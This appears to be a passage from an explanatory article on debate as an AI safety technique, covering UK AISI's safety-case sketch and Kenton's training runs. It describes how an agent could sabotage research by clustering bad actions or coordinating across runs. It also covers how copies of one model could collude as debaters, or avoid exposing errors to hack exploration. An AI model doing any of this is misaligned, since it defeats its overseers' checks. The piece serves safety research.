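The first of these requires a solution to obfuscated arguments. UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate, which helps only if the arguments are stable. The second requires human input with few systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and a model that simulates the human judges may add more errors. False claims could also survive if debaters use a word in different senses in different branches. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator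 debate can't. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two.

For the last two steps, the developer has to limit what the system can do. In the sketch, an AI agent does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The operators then reset the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false paper, one false paper in a thousand would pass three debates. But if the judge has a blind spot, the same false paper may pass all three.

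Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions in one run. The agent averages one bad action per run, but it could still sabotage the research by taking ten in one run out of ten and none in the others. The developer therefore needs evidence that bad actions don't cluster, as well as a low average. The runs must also be unable to coordinate, or the agent could spread its sabotage over several of them.

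The sketch applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes do little damage. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, retraining the system afterwards would come too late. UK AISI concluded in 2025 that, even for low stakes, the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

### When two copies of one model don't oppose each other

Every version of debate relies on the critic trying to expose flaws in the proposer's argument, but the two are often copies of one model. In Kenton's 2026 training runs, the copies' rewards always added up to 1, so a model that optimized only the total would gain nothing by opposing itself. A model whose goal was to get a false answer accepted could, as critic, let the proposer win.

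However, training acts on the reward each turn earned for the debater that made it, not on the total. A critique that exposes an error and wins more votes therefore becomes more likely, even though the other copy loses. This only works if the model writes such critiques at least occasionally. If both copies consistently avoid exposing a certain kind of error, training has no such critiques to reinforce, so this is another case of exploration hacking.

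Kenton and colleagues accept that misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge, but argue that debate training should begin before models are misaligned enough to do so, and should then ensure at each step that models gain nothing by colluding. For a model that developers already distrust, they suggest training it for debate first, then occasionally running full debates to catch bad behaviour. The critic models in their own runs largely stopped conceding during training, so rewards can overcome a habit of agreeing. The runs did not include the harder test of models that deliberately plan to collude.

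Africa reports that AI debaters tend to agree too readily and have trouble taking on a debater's incentives. Training them to be aggressive might make them unpleasant outside debates, or teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

UK AISI also suggests that copies might coordinate even if they cannot communicate, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Resetting the data centre between runs would not prevent this.

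Copies can also fail to oppose each other because neither sees the error. An audience member asked Bowman what happens if both debaters are confidently wrong because they lack the right theory. He answered that the judge must never just pick the better debater. She has to verify the evidence and the logic herself, and a winning case should often come close to a proof. A judge who works this way doesn't depend on the debaters to raise every important consideration, but her debates may become very long, and Bowman accepts that debate won't be able to settle some questions.
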